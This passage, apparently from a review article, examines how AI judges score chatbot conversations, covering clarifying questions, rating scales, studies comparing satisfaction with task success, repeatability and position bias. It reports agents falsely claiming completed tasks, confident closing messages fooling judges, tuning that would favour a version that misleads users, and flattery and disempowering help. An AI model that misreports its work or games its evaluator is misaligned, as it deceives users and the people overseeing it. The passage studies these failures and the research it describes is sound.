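So if the chatbot's failures had become much harder to spot, the judges could have reported the whole rise even though the chatbot had not improved. A change that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Piskala and colleagues warn that their method may miss answers that are fluent but false, and a stronger model may well write more convincing ones. Human labels for samples from the start and end of the period would help settle the question, as would records of task success, such as whether the leave requests went through.

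### When the best reply is a question

Suppose the chatbot had answered "Can you add more detail?" by asking, "About the gap or about your experience? And does the 250-word limit still apply?" This reply would be useful, but because it contains no letter, a judge that checked it against the five goals might mark them all as ignored. If a judge failed this turn because it only looked for a finished result, the goal would fail under Piskala and colleagues' rule, even if the next letter was exactly what the applicant wanted.

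The documentation for Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator*, part of a toolkit for testing chatbots, gives a similar example. A user asks for a flight to be booked, and the session ends with the chatbot listing flights and asking, "Would you like me to book one?" The evaluator fails the session. That is correct for task success, since the chatbot hadn't booked a flight, but harsh on the reply, because the user hadn't yet chosen a flight. The toolkit also lets developers write their own criteria, and its example accepts either a booking confirmation or next steps, so the same session might pass under that wording.

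One remedy is to tell the judge that questions can be good replies. *PopAlign*'s prompt says that asking for clarification is better than guessing when a request is ambiguous. Under TD-Eval's rules for restaurant bookings, the chatbot should ask for vital details that are missing. But a judge that credited every question would reward a chatbot for asking for information the user had already given.

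Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues (2026), in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, make the credit depend on what the user asked. They built STARe for eBay's shopping chatbot, to replace a single score from 1 to 5 for how well a reply resolved the user's query. The old score could penalise a friendly answer to "hey there!" because the answer completed no task. STARe asks its questions in tiers:

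1. Does the reply contain a critical failure, such as forgetting the conversation, inventing a fact or failing to clarify an ambiguous request? If so, it is Bad, and the process stops.
2. What kind of request is this, and does the reply do what that kind requires? The judge picks from about 20 kinds and rates the reply Bad, Acceptable or Excellent.
3. If the reply is Excellent so far, does it have a weakness in tone, structure or suggested next steps, or does it miss part of the request? Any of these lowers it to Acceptable.

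If a user searches for just "Apple", the chatbot should ask which meaning the user intends under the second tier, and a premature guess counts as a violation. If the judge also classed "Can you add more detail?" as ambiguous, the chatbot's question would pass and the 310-word letter could fail for guessing. If the judge classed the message as a clear request, the question could fail and the letter could pass.

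The score depends heavily on how the judge classifies the request. Four human experts agreed on the kind of request with a kappa of 0.93, and adding the judge as a fifth rater lowered this to 0.85. The drop understates how often the judge differed from the experts, because six of the ten pairs among five raters are still pairs of experts. The four pairs that include the judge would have to average about 0.73. On whether the reply had the right substance, kappa was only 0.61 with or without the judge, so the judge disagreed with the experts about as often as they disagreed with one another.

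STARe's requirements come from eBay's product team, not the individual user. They can establish that the chatbot was right to reply with a question, but not that a user's letter had to stay under 250 words. A judge of stated goals could still follow the order of STARe's tiers. It would first check whether the request was clear enough to act on and, if it wasn't, whether the reply asked about the unclear part. It would check the reply against each of the user's goals only if the reply attempted the task.

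### Pass or fail, or a scale

hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals*, a practitioner's advice to companies that test chatbots, recommends pass-or-fail decisions because they force a team to define success. Its example is a workplace assistant that asks an employee how a project with a colleague went. The employee has no feedback to give, and the assistant accepts this politely. The verdict is a fail, partly because the exchange produced nothing of value and the assistant never tried to find out why. Having to choose did produce a clear definition of success, but it was the company's definition. The employee had only said that he or she had no feedback, and the assistant respected that.

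Singh and colleagues add that fine scales seem more precise than they are and make human ratings less stable. Pass-or-fail verdicts are also easier to test, because calculating sensitivity and specificity requires a clear line between passing and failing.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, judges giving such verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average. That figure probably overstates their ability, because they were given the correct answers, which a judge of stated goals does not have. The researchers also took the majority verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an item. Judges with high accuracy still differed in the kinds of errors they made. Giving the judges more detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that were wrong passes by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

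The main argument for a scale is that a pass-or-fail score loses information. Acikgoz and colleagues object that all-or-nothing measures treat a restaurant in the right area with the wrong cuisine as no better than a complete miss. A letter of 251 words and one of 400 would both fail the applicant's limit, though the first needs much less cutting. Scales can also show gradual change. When Dongre and colleagues reminded simulated users of their goals partway through, the average score for one model rose by about half a point, which a pass mark of 4 might have hidden.

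Studies differ on which scale is best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and scores on finer scales such as 0 to 100 were slightly closer to human ratings than scores on coarser ones such as 1 to 7. With all scores converted to a seven-point range, the average error was 0.44 points for the finer scales and 0.55 for the coarser ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six varied tests. People and models agreed most on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10. These models were older and did not reason before answering, and the tasks were different, so the two results may not conflict.

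Li and colleagues also found that the same model could give inconsistent scores on different scales, especially for open-ended tasks, so a developer who changes the scale midway can't safely convert the old scores to the new one. Neither group compared a scale with pass-or-fail verdicts on the same items or tested stated goals. For now, the choice between scale and verdict has to depend on the kind of goal. A word limit needs only a pass or fail, and the judge can report the word count alongside it. Plainness of tone is a matter of degree, so a scale suits it better, provided the rubric describes each level.

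### Verdicts on the cover letter

Suppose the chatbot writes three letters for the applicant. The first has 190 words and an inflated style, with phrases such as "thrilled to leverage my passion". The second has 235 words, is plainly written and says that she "took two years away from work for family reasons". The third has 310 words, is just as plain, adds examples from her last job and says that she was caring for her father. The last column shows what would have happened if the chatbot had asked its question at turn 3 instead.

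| Goal | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3: letter | Turn 3: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a cover letter for an office manager's post | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | No new letter |
| 2. Keep it under 250 words | Confirm | Confirm | Contradict | No new letter |
| 3. Use a plain tone | Contradict | Confirm | Confirm | No new letter |
| 4. Explain the gap in employment from 2022 to 2024 | Not yet stated | Disputed | Confirm | No new letter |
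| 5. Add more detail | Not yet stated | Not yet stated | Confirm | Waiting for her answer |

The dispute at turn 2 is about the phrase "family reasons". One careful reader could say that it explains the gap and is suitably discreet. Another could say that the letter replaced the actual reason the applicant gave with a phrase that explains very little. OnGoal's labels make the choice harder, because a vague explanation neither contradicts the goal nor quite ignores it. A stricter rubric would produce a consistent verdict, but only the applicant knows how much she wants to tell an employer. Until she says, neither verdict is a mistake.

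If the chatbot asks its question, the second letter remains the current draft and its verdicts still apply. If it writes the third letter, the only remaining problem in the table is its length. Goal Success Rate would count all three turns as one failed goal and attribute the failure to the wrong tone in turn 1. The chatbot had already fixed the tone by turn 2, so the developer would learn about a fault that no longer exists, while the applicant's letter would still be 61 words too long.

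## Approval, stated goals and actual success

A judge can agree closely with human raters and still be wrong about whether users got what they wanted, because the raters may be wrong too. This is hard to show with cover letters, since nobody can look up whether a letter worked. It is easier in customer service, where a chatbot is supposed to change an order or a booking and a program can check whether it did.

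In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) used such a check to test a common way of choosing between chatbots. In this method, a company has a language model play the customers, has a judge score the conversations, and releases the version with the higher score. The researchers compared the scores with what had actually happened to the orders and bookings.

### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

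The conversations came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks. Its chatbots are agents that can use software tools to look up and change records. After each conversation, a program compares the final records with the correct ones. The airline check uses no language model. In retail, a language model also checks some statements, and this extra check changed the result in 4.5% of the runs where it applied.

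Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 configurations of models from six companies in about 3,700 conversations. Two kinds of judge scored each conversation from 1 to 7. The informed judge received the customer's task, the conversation and the agent's tool calls, and its rubric prioritized company policy and resolving the task. The shopper judge received only the dialogue and was set up to respond as a customer reporting how the conversation felt.

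Three people also rated a separate sample of 150 conversations without knowing which had succeeded. Like the shopper judge, they saw only the words. Their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics".

Scores from two judge models had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the panel's satisfaction ratings, about as high as the correlation among the panel members. That is a good result by the usual standard, but the panel's ratings did not indicate whether a conversation had succeeded. Of the 40 conversations the panel rated as satisfying (5 or higher), 23 had failed. This failure rate of 57.5% is almost the same as the 57.3% for the whole sample.

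In one of the failures, a customer wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, V-neck and polyester. The agent reports that both changes are complete and the customer leaves happy, but one of the orders has not changed. The panel gave this conversation 5.5, and both judges gave it 7.

| Rater | Evidence | Failed, among conversations rated 5 or higher | Failed, among all conversations |
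|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel, 150 conversations | Words only | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Shopper judge, full set | Words only | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Informed judge, full set | Task, words and tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The shopper judge's error was slightly lower than the error from always predicting the base rate, and the informed judge's error was half the base-rate error. The AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the shopper judge got 0.49 and the informed judge got 0.73.

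Even the informed judge is a poor replacement for the success check. It accepted 1,460 conversations, of which 292 had failed. It rejected about 80% of the failed conversations but accepted only about 53% of the successful ones.

Satisfaction also depended on the customer's personality. Bodhwani and colleagues had the simulated customers act out six personalities. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but the shopper judge's scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

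### How much weight the 57.5% can bear

With only 40 satisfying conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 41% to 73%. That interval alone is consistent with satisfaction being a moderately useful signal, but the rest of the sample makes this less likely. Of the 110 conversations that the panel did not find satisfying, 63 (also 57.3%) had failed, and the correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 was slightly negative, at −0.15.

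The figure can't be used to estimate how often satisfied customers had failed conversations, because Bodhwani and colleagues stratified the sample and more than half of it consisted of failures. The 150 conversations also came from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of these cut the agent off after six steps. It failed every task, but the panel still gave it an average of 4.6 because each message read well until the conversation stopped. Satisfaction may be more informative about agents that haven't been impaired. In the full set, which had no impaired agents, 24.1% of the retail conversations that satisfied the shopper judge had failed, but the share for airline conversations was 62.1%.

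The customers were simulated, which may also matter. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 31 language models playing the same role. The models volunteered more information and pushed back less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of the people's. The agent succeeded in 64% of conversations with people and in up to 78% with simulated customers.

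Bodhwani and colleagues checked for this by repeating part of the experiment with GPT-5.4 as the customer. Of the conversations that satisfied the shopper judge, 69.8% had failed. They take this as confirmation because it is far above the 20% they consider the limit for a sound judge. But 79% of all conversations in that run had failed. With the original simulator, 52.9% of satisfying conversations had failed, compared with 68% of all conversations. In both runs, then, satisfying conversations were somewhat more likely than average to have succeeded, so it is too strong to say that satisfaction in general gives "no information".

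#### What the benchmark counts as success

A bigger problem is that the benchmark can define success differently from the customer. In an example from *τ-bench* (2024), a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes that an agent that breaks policy scores zero even if it gives the customer what they asked for. Refusal is the correct outcome so often that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

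The agent therefore succeeds when it rightly turns down a customer, who may leave annoyed, and fails when it is talked into a forbidden refund by a customer who may be delighted. Both cases weaken the link between satisfaction and success, even though the customers correctly judge whether they got what they asked for. τ²-bench kept the retail and airline tasks, so such cases probably account for some of GAUGE's gap, especially on the airline tasks.

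The check can also be wrong or too strict. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes it as requiring the final database to be identical to a single correct outcome and looking for required information by matching text. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks in the original benchmark that have grading errors or involve cancellations that conflict with the stated policy.

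People can disagree widely with the check even when they are asked about success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants said after each conversation whether the task had succeeded. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Some participants probably believed an agent that reported a change it had not made. In other cases, the check may have rejected a reasonable solution or passed a refusal that left the customer with nothing. The percentages don't show how common each explanation is.

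GAUGE still supports a narrower finding. When people rate how a conversation felt and cannot see what the agent did, their ratings are a poor guide to whether the agent succeeded. A judge's agreement with such ratings therefore can't establish that the judge detects success.

### What the judge needs to see

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence and not on how capable the model is. But their comparison can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of instructions, because the informed judge was told to assess policy and task resolution while the shopper judge was told to report a feeling. The informed judge also did much worse on the panel's 150 conversations than on the full set. Of the 63 it accepted, 30 (48%) had failed. Failures were more common in the panel's conversations, but that explains only part of the difference.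 With the error rates the judge had on the full set, about 33% of the conversations it accepted would have failed.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the evidence. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who asked agents to carry out tasks on copies of real websites. When the agent finished, the simulated user said whether it believed the task was done, then saw what had changed on the site and answered again. Of 800 runs that failed the success check, the simulated users believed 56% were done before seeing the changes and 27% afterward. The model, the user profile and the conversation stayed the same. Being asked twice may have hinted that something was wrong, but a drop this large suggests that showing the outcome matters.

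The same benchmark shows how a fixed check can miss a stated goal. One simulated user, an older person hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out, and the agent stopped before sending one. The success check failed the run because the original task was to send the offer, but the user rated the run 5 out of 5. Li and colleagues found 1,230 runs that scored lower with a user's version of the task than with the original wording. In 11.2% of these, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to. A judge that worked from the user's own words should pass those runs.

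A judge may not use the evidence it is given. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, where an agent reports an outcome, such as a refund, that the database doesn't contain. Five judge models assessed τ²-bench conversations under several conditions, including some with the whole conversation and its tool results, one without the agent's final message, and one with the full task specification. No combination of judge and condition had an AUC above 0.65 for telling false successes from real ones. The best judge scored 0.64 without the final message and 0.63 with the task specification. Judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof that the task was complete, regardless of what had happened.

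These results conflict with GAUGE less than they seem to, because Advani's main test used older judge models and left out failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to recognise. The test does show that a judge can have the relevant records and still rely on the agent's account of them. A simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies did better, with an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, but its AUC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

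The safest way to judge stated goals is to have a program extract the decisive fact and give it to the judge. A judge given "Order 2: unchanged" would be less likely to make a mistake than one that had to work this out from 13 tool calls. Giving the judge a word count for a cover letter serves the same purpose.

### Choosing between agents

The informed judge was much better at ranking agents than at assessing single conversations. Its average scores for the agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates. Averaging removes much of the error in individual scores, and the agents' success rates varied widely, from 28% to 87%. The judge tended to favour models from its own company, but this did not disrupt the ranking.

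Developers more often have to choose between two similar versions, and the judge did worse at this. Among 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the less successful agent in 27 (31%), compared with less than 1% of pairs that were further apart. The confidence interval for the 31% runs from 12% to 50%, so the judge may have been quite good at these close comparisons or no better than chance.

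Some of the 27 errors may be correct rankings, because the data do not always establish which agent is better. For example, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 77% of its tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 78%, each with a standard error of 3 points. Averaging four judges also produced 27 errors, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. It helped to let the judge abstain when the gap between two scores was within its sampling noise. The judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs, and about 15% of those rankings were wrong.

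Satisfaction was also of some use in telling which agent was better. The shopper judge preferred the worse agent in 30% of the close pairs and 10% of the others. Agents that succeed more often also tend to be more pleasant to deal with, even if a pleasant conversation is weak evidence that the particular task succeeded.

### Writing and advice

For most requests to a chatbot, no database holds the answer. This helps the judge in one respect, because it can read the whole result, such as a cover letter. In the T-shirt failure, the agent claimed to have done something out of sight. The equivalent here is minor, such as a false claim about the letter's length.

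The case closest to writing in Bodhwani and colleagues' paper is a set of 50 maths tutoring conversations with human ratings. People rated 31 of them 8 out of 10 or higher, but 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. In one of the 12, 11 players each pass to every other player three times, and the student has to find the total number of passes. The tutor correctly works out that each player makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165, when the answer is 330. The human rating was 10 out of 10, while the informed judge gave the conversation 1 out of 7. The judge could reach that score by working through the problem, without any hidden evidence.

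Unlike a maths problem, a request to "use a plain tone" has no right answer. For the job applicant, full success might mean getting an interview. That depends on the other applicants as well as the letter, so we would learn very little about the chatbot from one outcome. With advice, the outcome may come months later, and the chatbot seldom receives that information. Nobody can compute an equivalent of the 57.5% for such requests.

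The gap between approval and success probably varies a lot between requests. If someone asks for a limerick for their own amusement, being amused is most of what they wanted. Someone who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit doesn't know the answer, so their approval is weak evidence that the reply is right. A job applicant who asks for a cover letter is somewhere in between, because she can judge whether the letter sounds like her but not how an employer will read it.

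The applicant's goals therefore need different checks. Comparing the letter with the conversation is enough to check the word limit and the facts about the gap, but tone needs human raters, who should rate whether the letter is plain rather than whether they enjoyed it.

### When the stated goal is against the user's interest

Suppose the applicant changes her mind about the gap and writes, "Just say I was a freelance office manager from 2022 to 2024." She has already told the chatbot that she was looking after her father. A letter claiming she had this job would do what she asked, but she could lose the post if the employer checked. A more helpful reply would point out this risk and offer a sentence about caring for her father instead. A judge using her latest goal would label the dishonest letter "confirm" and the honest reply "contradict". Both verdicts would be accurate, but a developer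 who used them to measure quality would prefer the less helpful reply.

A judge told to pass whatever serves the user's real interests may not be able to tell from the conversation what those interests are, and could excuse a chatbot that overrules its users. If the applicant asks for a plain tone and the chatbot writes an enthusiastic letter because employers supposedly like enthusiasm, the reply should fail. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?* that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower that person, even if its intentions are good.

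A better solution is to leave the goal verdict unchanged and add a second one. For the second verdict, the judge could check whether the reply raises a specific problem that the user may not have considered and leaves her free to decide. The warning about the invented job would pass, but a lecture on enthusiasm would fail because the applicant has already considered tone and made her choice. The invented job would also deceive the employer, so the judge would need another rule for harm to people other than the user.

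Sharma and colleagues found real examples of harmful help when they used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Some people who sent messages the chatbot had drafted later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A judge that checked only whether the drafts served the user's stated goal would have had no reason to fail any of them. Judging one reply at a time would also miss the dependence, which built up over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, which could lead users to form distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

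#### Judging harmful dynamics separately

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, offer a worked-out version of the separate verdict. With advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff, they wrote a code of conduct for chatbots and turned it into requirements that a judge can apply to a single reply. The chatbot should not, for example:

- defer to the user's claims when they are wrong or questionable
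- offer praise that nobody asked for
- present itself as a replacement for human company
- prolong the conversation beyond what the user wanted

The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each requirement separately, and helpfulness doesn't affect the verdict. A reply could contain a perfect cover letter and still fail for telling the applicant that nobody else understands her as well as the chatbot does. The stated goal still affects some verdicts, because whether a reply prolongs the conversation depends on what the user came for, and an informed adult can waive some requirements, for instance by asking for role-play.

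The test uses 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. Of the messages, 322 are real messages to ChatGPT and the rest are rewritten from real ones. Among 26 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra violated 19.2% of the checks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on general ability. Huang and colleagues chose messages that tend to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They also stress that they measure behaviour that may lead to harm, not harm itself.

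On 90 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.71, close to the annotators' 0.76 with each other. A second study measured each requirement separately and found the judge weakest on deference (kappa 0.42) and flattery (0.44), which are two easy ways for a chatbot to win approval. The annotators agreed with each other on flattery 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time, so an ambiguous rubric doesn't fully explain the judge's low agreement. Some rates also depend heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 classified 79% of replies as trying to prolong the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 classified 49% that way.

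### Tuning a chatbot to the judge

These weaknesses matter more once developers use a judge's scores to change the chatbot. They may try many prompts or models and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model to produce replies like those that scored well. Either way, the process favours anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps the user.

GAUGE's data show that satisfaction scores can mislead even when the choice is between two finished agents. The shopper judge gave one configuration of Qwen3-32B an average score of 5.60 and GPT-5.4 an average of 5.56, but the Qwen agent succeeded in 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 in 77%. A company that chose by satisfaction would have picked the agent that succeeded about half as often. The informed judge scored the more successful agent higher, giving GPT-5.4 an average of 5.62 and the Qwen agent 2.54.

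Repeated tuning is likely to make the problem worse, because it favors whatever the judge overrates. In a small test, Advani took agents that had admitted failure and rewrote only their closing messages to sound like confident reports of success. This reversed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and the judge is right whenever the agent is honest. If the agent admits its 20 failures, it gets 80 passes. If it claims success every time and fools the judge in a quarter of the failures, it gets 85, so a developer choosing by score would keep the version that misleads its users.

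Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. These ratings come only from users who chose to give one, and the finding may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. Even so, a chatbot trained only on those ratings would be rewarded for encouraging such conversations. Many chatbots are trained partly with a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer and supplies the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

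None of these studies tuned a chatbot to a judge and then measured the effect on its users, so the size of that effect is uncertain. The outcome is also not inevitable. The lowest violation rate in Huang and colleagues' test fell from 27.2% for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released in September, which suggests that developers can reduce flattery and similar behaviour when they try.

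Scoring replies on stated goals instead of approval would remove some of the incentive to flatter but create other incentives. A chatbot tuned only on a judge's verdicts about those goals would learn to include the invented job in the applicant's letter, since warning her about it would lower its score. It might also learn to say that it had met each goal, if the judge gave credit for saying so. Bodhwani and colleagues advise developers to pair any satisfaction score with a check of actual success, and to repeat the comparison whenever the judge, the simulated customers or the set of candidates changes. Only some goals for a cover letter can be checked this way. Tuning could make the chatbot reliably meet word limits while its tone shifted toward whatever the judge scored highly.

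## How far judges agree with people and with themselves

A judge can agree with itself across runs, with other judges, or with people, and good results on one of these are weak evidence of the others. Suppose a judge decides that the applicant's letter meets her goal of a plain tone. The same judge might give the opposite verdict on a second run, and so might a different judge. Even if every judge passed the letter every time, people might still find it stuffy.

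Poor repeatability limits how often a judge can agree with people. If a judge passes a particular letter in 70% of its runs, a single run can match a fixed human rating of that letter at most 70% of the time. Good repeatability does not guarantee agreement, since a program that passes every reply also repeats itself perfectly.

### Running the same judge again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. At 0, the model takes the most probable word each time, which should remove most of the variation.

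Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this variation on 29 tasks, including writing, coding and reasoning. Each task came with two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate is the share of runs that departed from the judge's most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

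The flip rate averaged 13.6%, so the judges gave their usual verdict in about 86% of runs. A minority of tasks accounted for most of the instability. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight tasks above 20%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini reached 56%. Its most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, both averaging above 9 out of 10, so judges would probably be steadier on easier comparisons.

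At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. The order of the answers may also cause some, because the experiment randomised it from run to run. On one task the flip rate was still 50% at temperature 0, about the rate we would expect from a judge that always picked the answer shown first.

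The judges also scored each answer on its own, which is closer to checking a reply against a goal. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.2 points. If the applicant's letter scores 8 and her next draft scores 9, the difference could easily be noise. Yagubyan estimates that noise made up 45% of the variance in the scores. That share would be lower for a more varied set of answers, because nearly all of these were good and differed little in quality.

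#### What a majority vote can fix

One remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's simulations, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. The 15 less stable tasks needed 15 runs to reach 90%.

If each run independently gives the judge's usual verdict with probability p, a majority of three gives that verdict with probability

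p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose a judge gives its more common verdict with probability p each time it is run, and the runs are independent. The majority of three runs will match that verdict 97% of the time when p is 0.9, but only 65% of the time when p is 0.6. Voting therefore removes most occasional slips but helps little when the judge's verdicts are almost evenly split.

More importantly, a majority vote tends to return the judge's usual verdict, whether or not it is right. Suppose the letter's tone isn't plain but the judge passes it in 70% of runs. A single run is then wrong 70% of the time. Adding runs would make the verdict more repeatable but less accurate, because a majority of three would be wrong 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

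### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. This requires two judgements per pair. Randomising the order requires only one and evens out the advantage over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

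Norman and colleagues tested for position bias as part of a larger experiment with 21 judges from nine providers, which produced about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. They used the human preferences in MT-Bench and also JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness. In the table, repeatability is a coefficient like kappa that works for more than two runs, where 1 means perfect agreement.

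| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping the order, JudgeBench | Kappa with the correct answers, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 4% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 4% | 2% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 11% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 8% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 19% | 37% | 0.29 |

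Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable judge in the experiment and also the most sensitive to order on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but the two results are compatible, because running an identical prompt again can't reveal an error that the prompt itself causes. Most judges were more sensitive to order on JudgeBench's harder questions, though the two strongest were slightly less so.

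A judge's overall position bias can also be small even when order changes many of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues measure this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. MiniMax M2.7's bias was only 2 points, yet swapping the order changed 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts. Changes that favour the first answer can cancel out changes that favour the second, and some of this judge's changes were probably random, because it was among the least repeatable judges. Qwen 3 8B's bias was 19 points, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If order changed 19% of its verdicts, the first answer's share could rise by at most about 10 points. The way the researchers counted ties may explain the difference.

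Yagubyan also reports position bias. GPT-4o-mini preferred "answer A" on 21 of the 29 tasks, and the paper describes A as the answer shown first. But GPT-4o-mini's median flip rate was 4%, and a judge that usually chose the first answer would have had flip rates near 50% when the order was random. A seems more likely to mean a particular answer to each task, regardless of order. GPT-4o-mini wrote those answers, so it may have been favouring its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges, or the answers may have been better.

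Norman and colleagues also looked for a preference for longer answers and found almost none. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. These values are suspiciously small, because with about 2,400 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02. The result may partly reflect how the researchers calculated the correlations. They also warn that the result comes from a single prompt.

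When a judge checks one reply against one goal, there is no second answer, so this kind of position bias can't occur. The order of the labels in the rubric, or of several goals in one prompt, could still have a similar effect. A developer can test for this by shuffling the order and counting how many verdicts change.

### A different judge or a different prompt

The most common verdicts of Yagubyan's two judges matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. If each task has one right verdict, at least one judge was wrong on each of the other seven, so their average error rate was at least 12%. It could be much higher, because judges can agree on a wrong verdict. Both of Yagubyan's judges came from OpenAI, and judges from different companies might agree less often.

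The wording of the prompt also mattered. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten tasks, running each judge 20 times per prompt. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a nearly even split can reverse in another 20 runs. A second set of runs with the first prompt would have shown how many changes to expect without rewording. Still, a developer who edits the rubric should rerun the judge on old replies before comparing them with new ones.

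### What 85% agreement with people means

The MT-Bench judge with raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of only 0.51 was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between the two measures for all 21 judges. They explain it as agreement by chance, which they put at about a third because a comparison has three possible outcomes. But that is too little chance agreement to produce the gap:

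(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 would correspond to raw agreement of about 67%, not 85%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 85% excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. In the original MT-Bench experiment, counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people by a similar amount. Much of the gap between 85% and 0.51 seems to come from disagreement about which answers are equally good, and the correction for chance accounts for the rest.

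The average gap was smaller on the other benchmarks, at about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs with one preferred and one rejected reply. Judges' rankings also varied by benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three.

Part of the reshuffling comes from how little separates the judges on MT-Bench, where their kappas range only from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. Three successive OpenAI models illustrate the difference:

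| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

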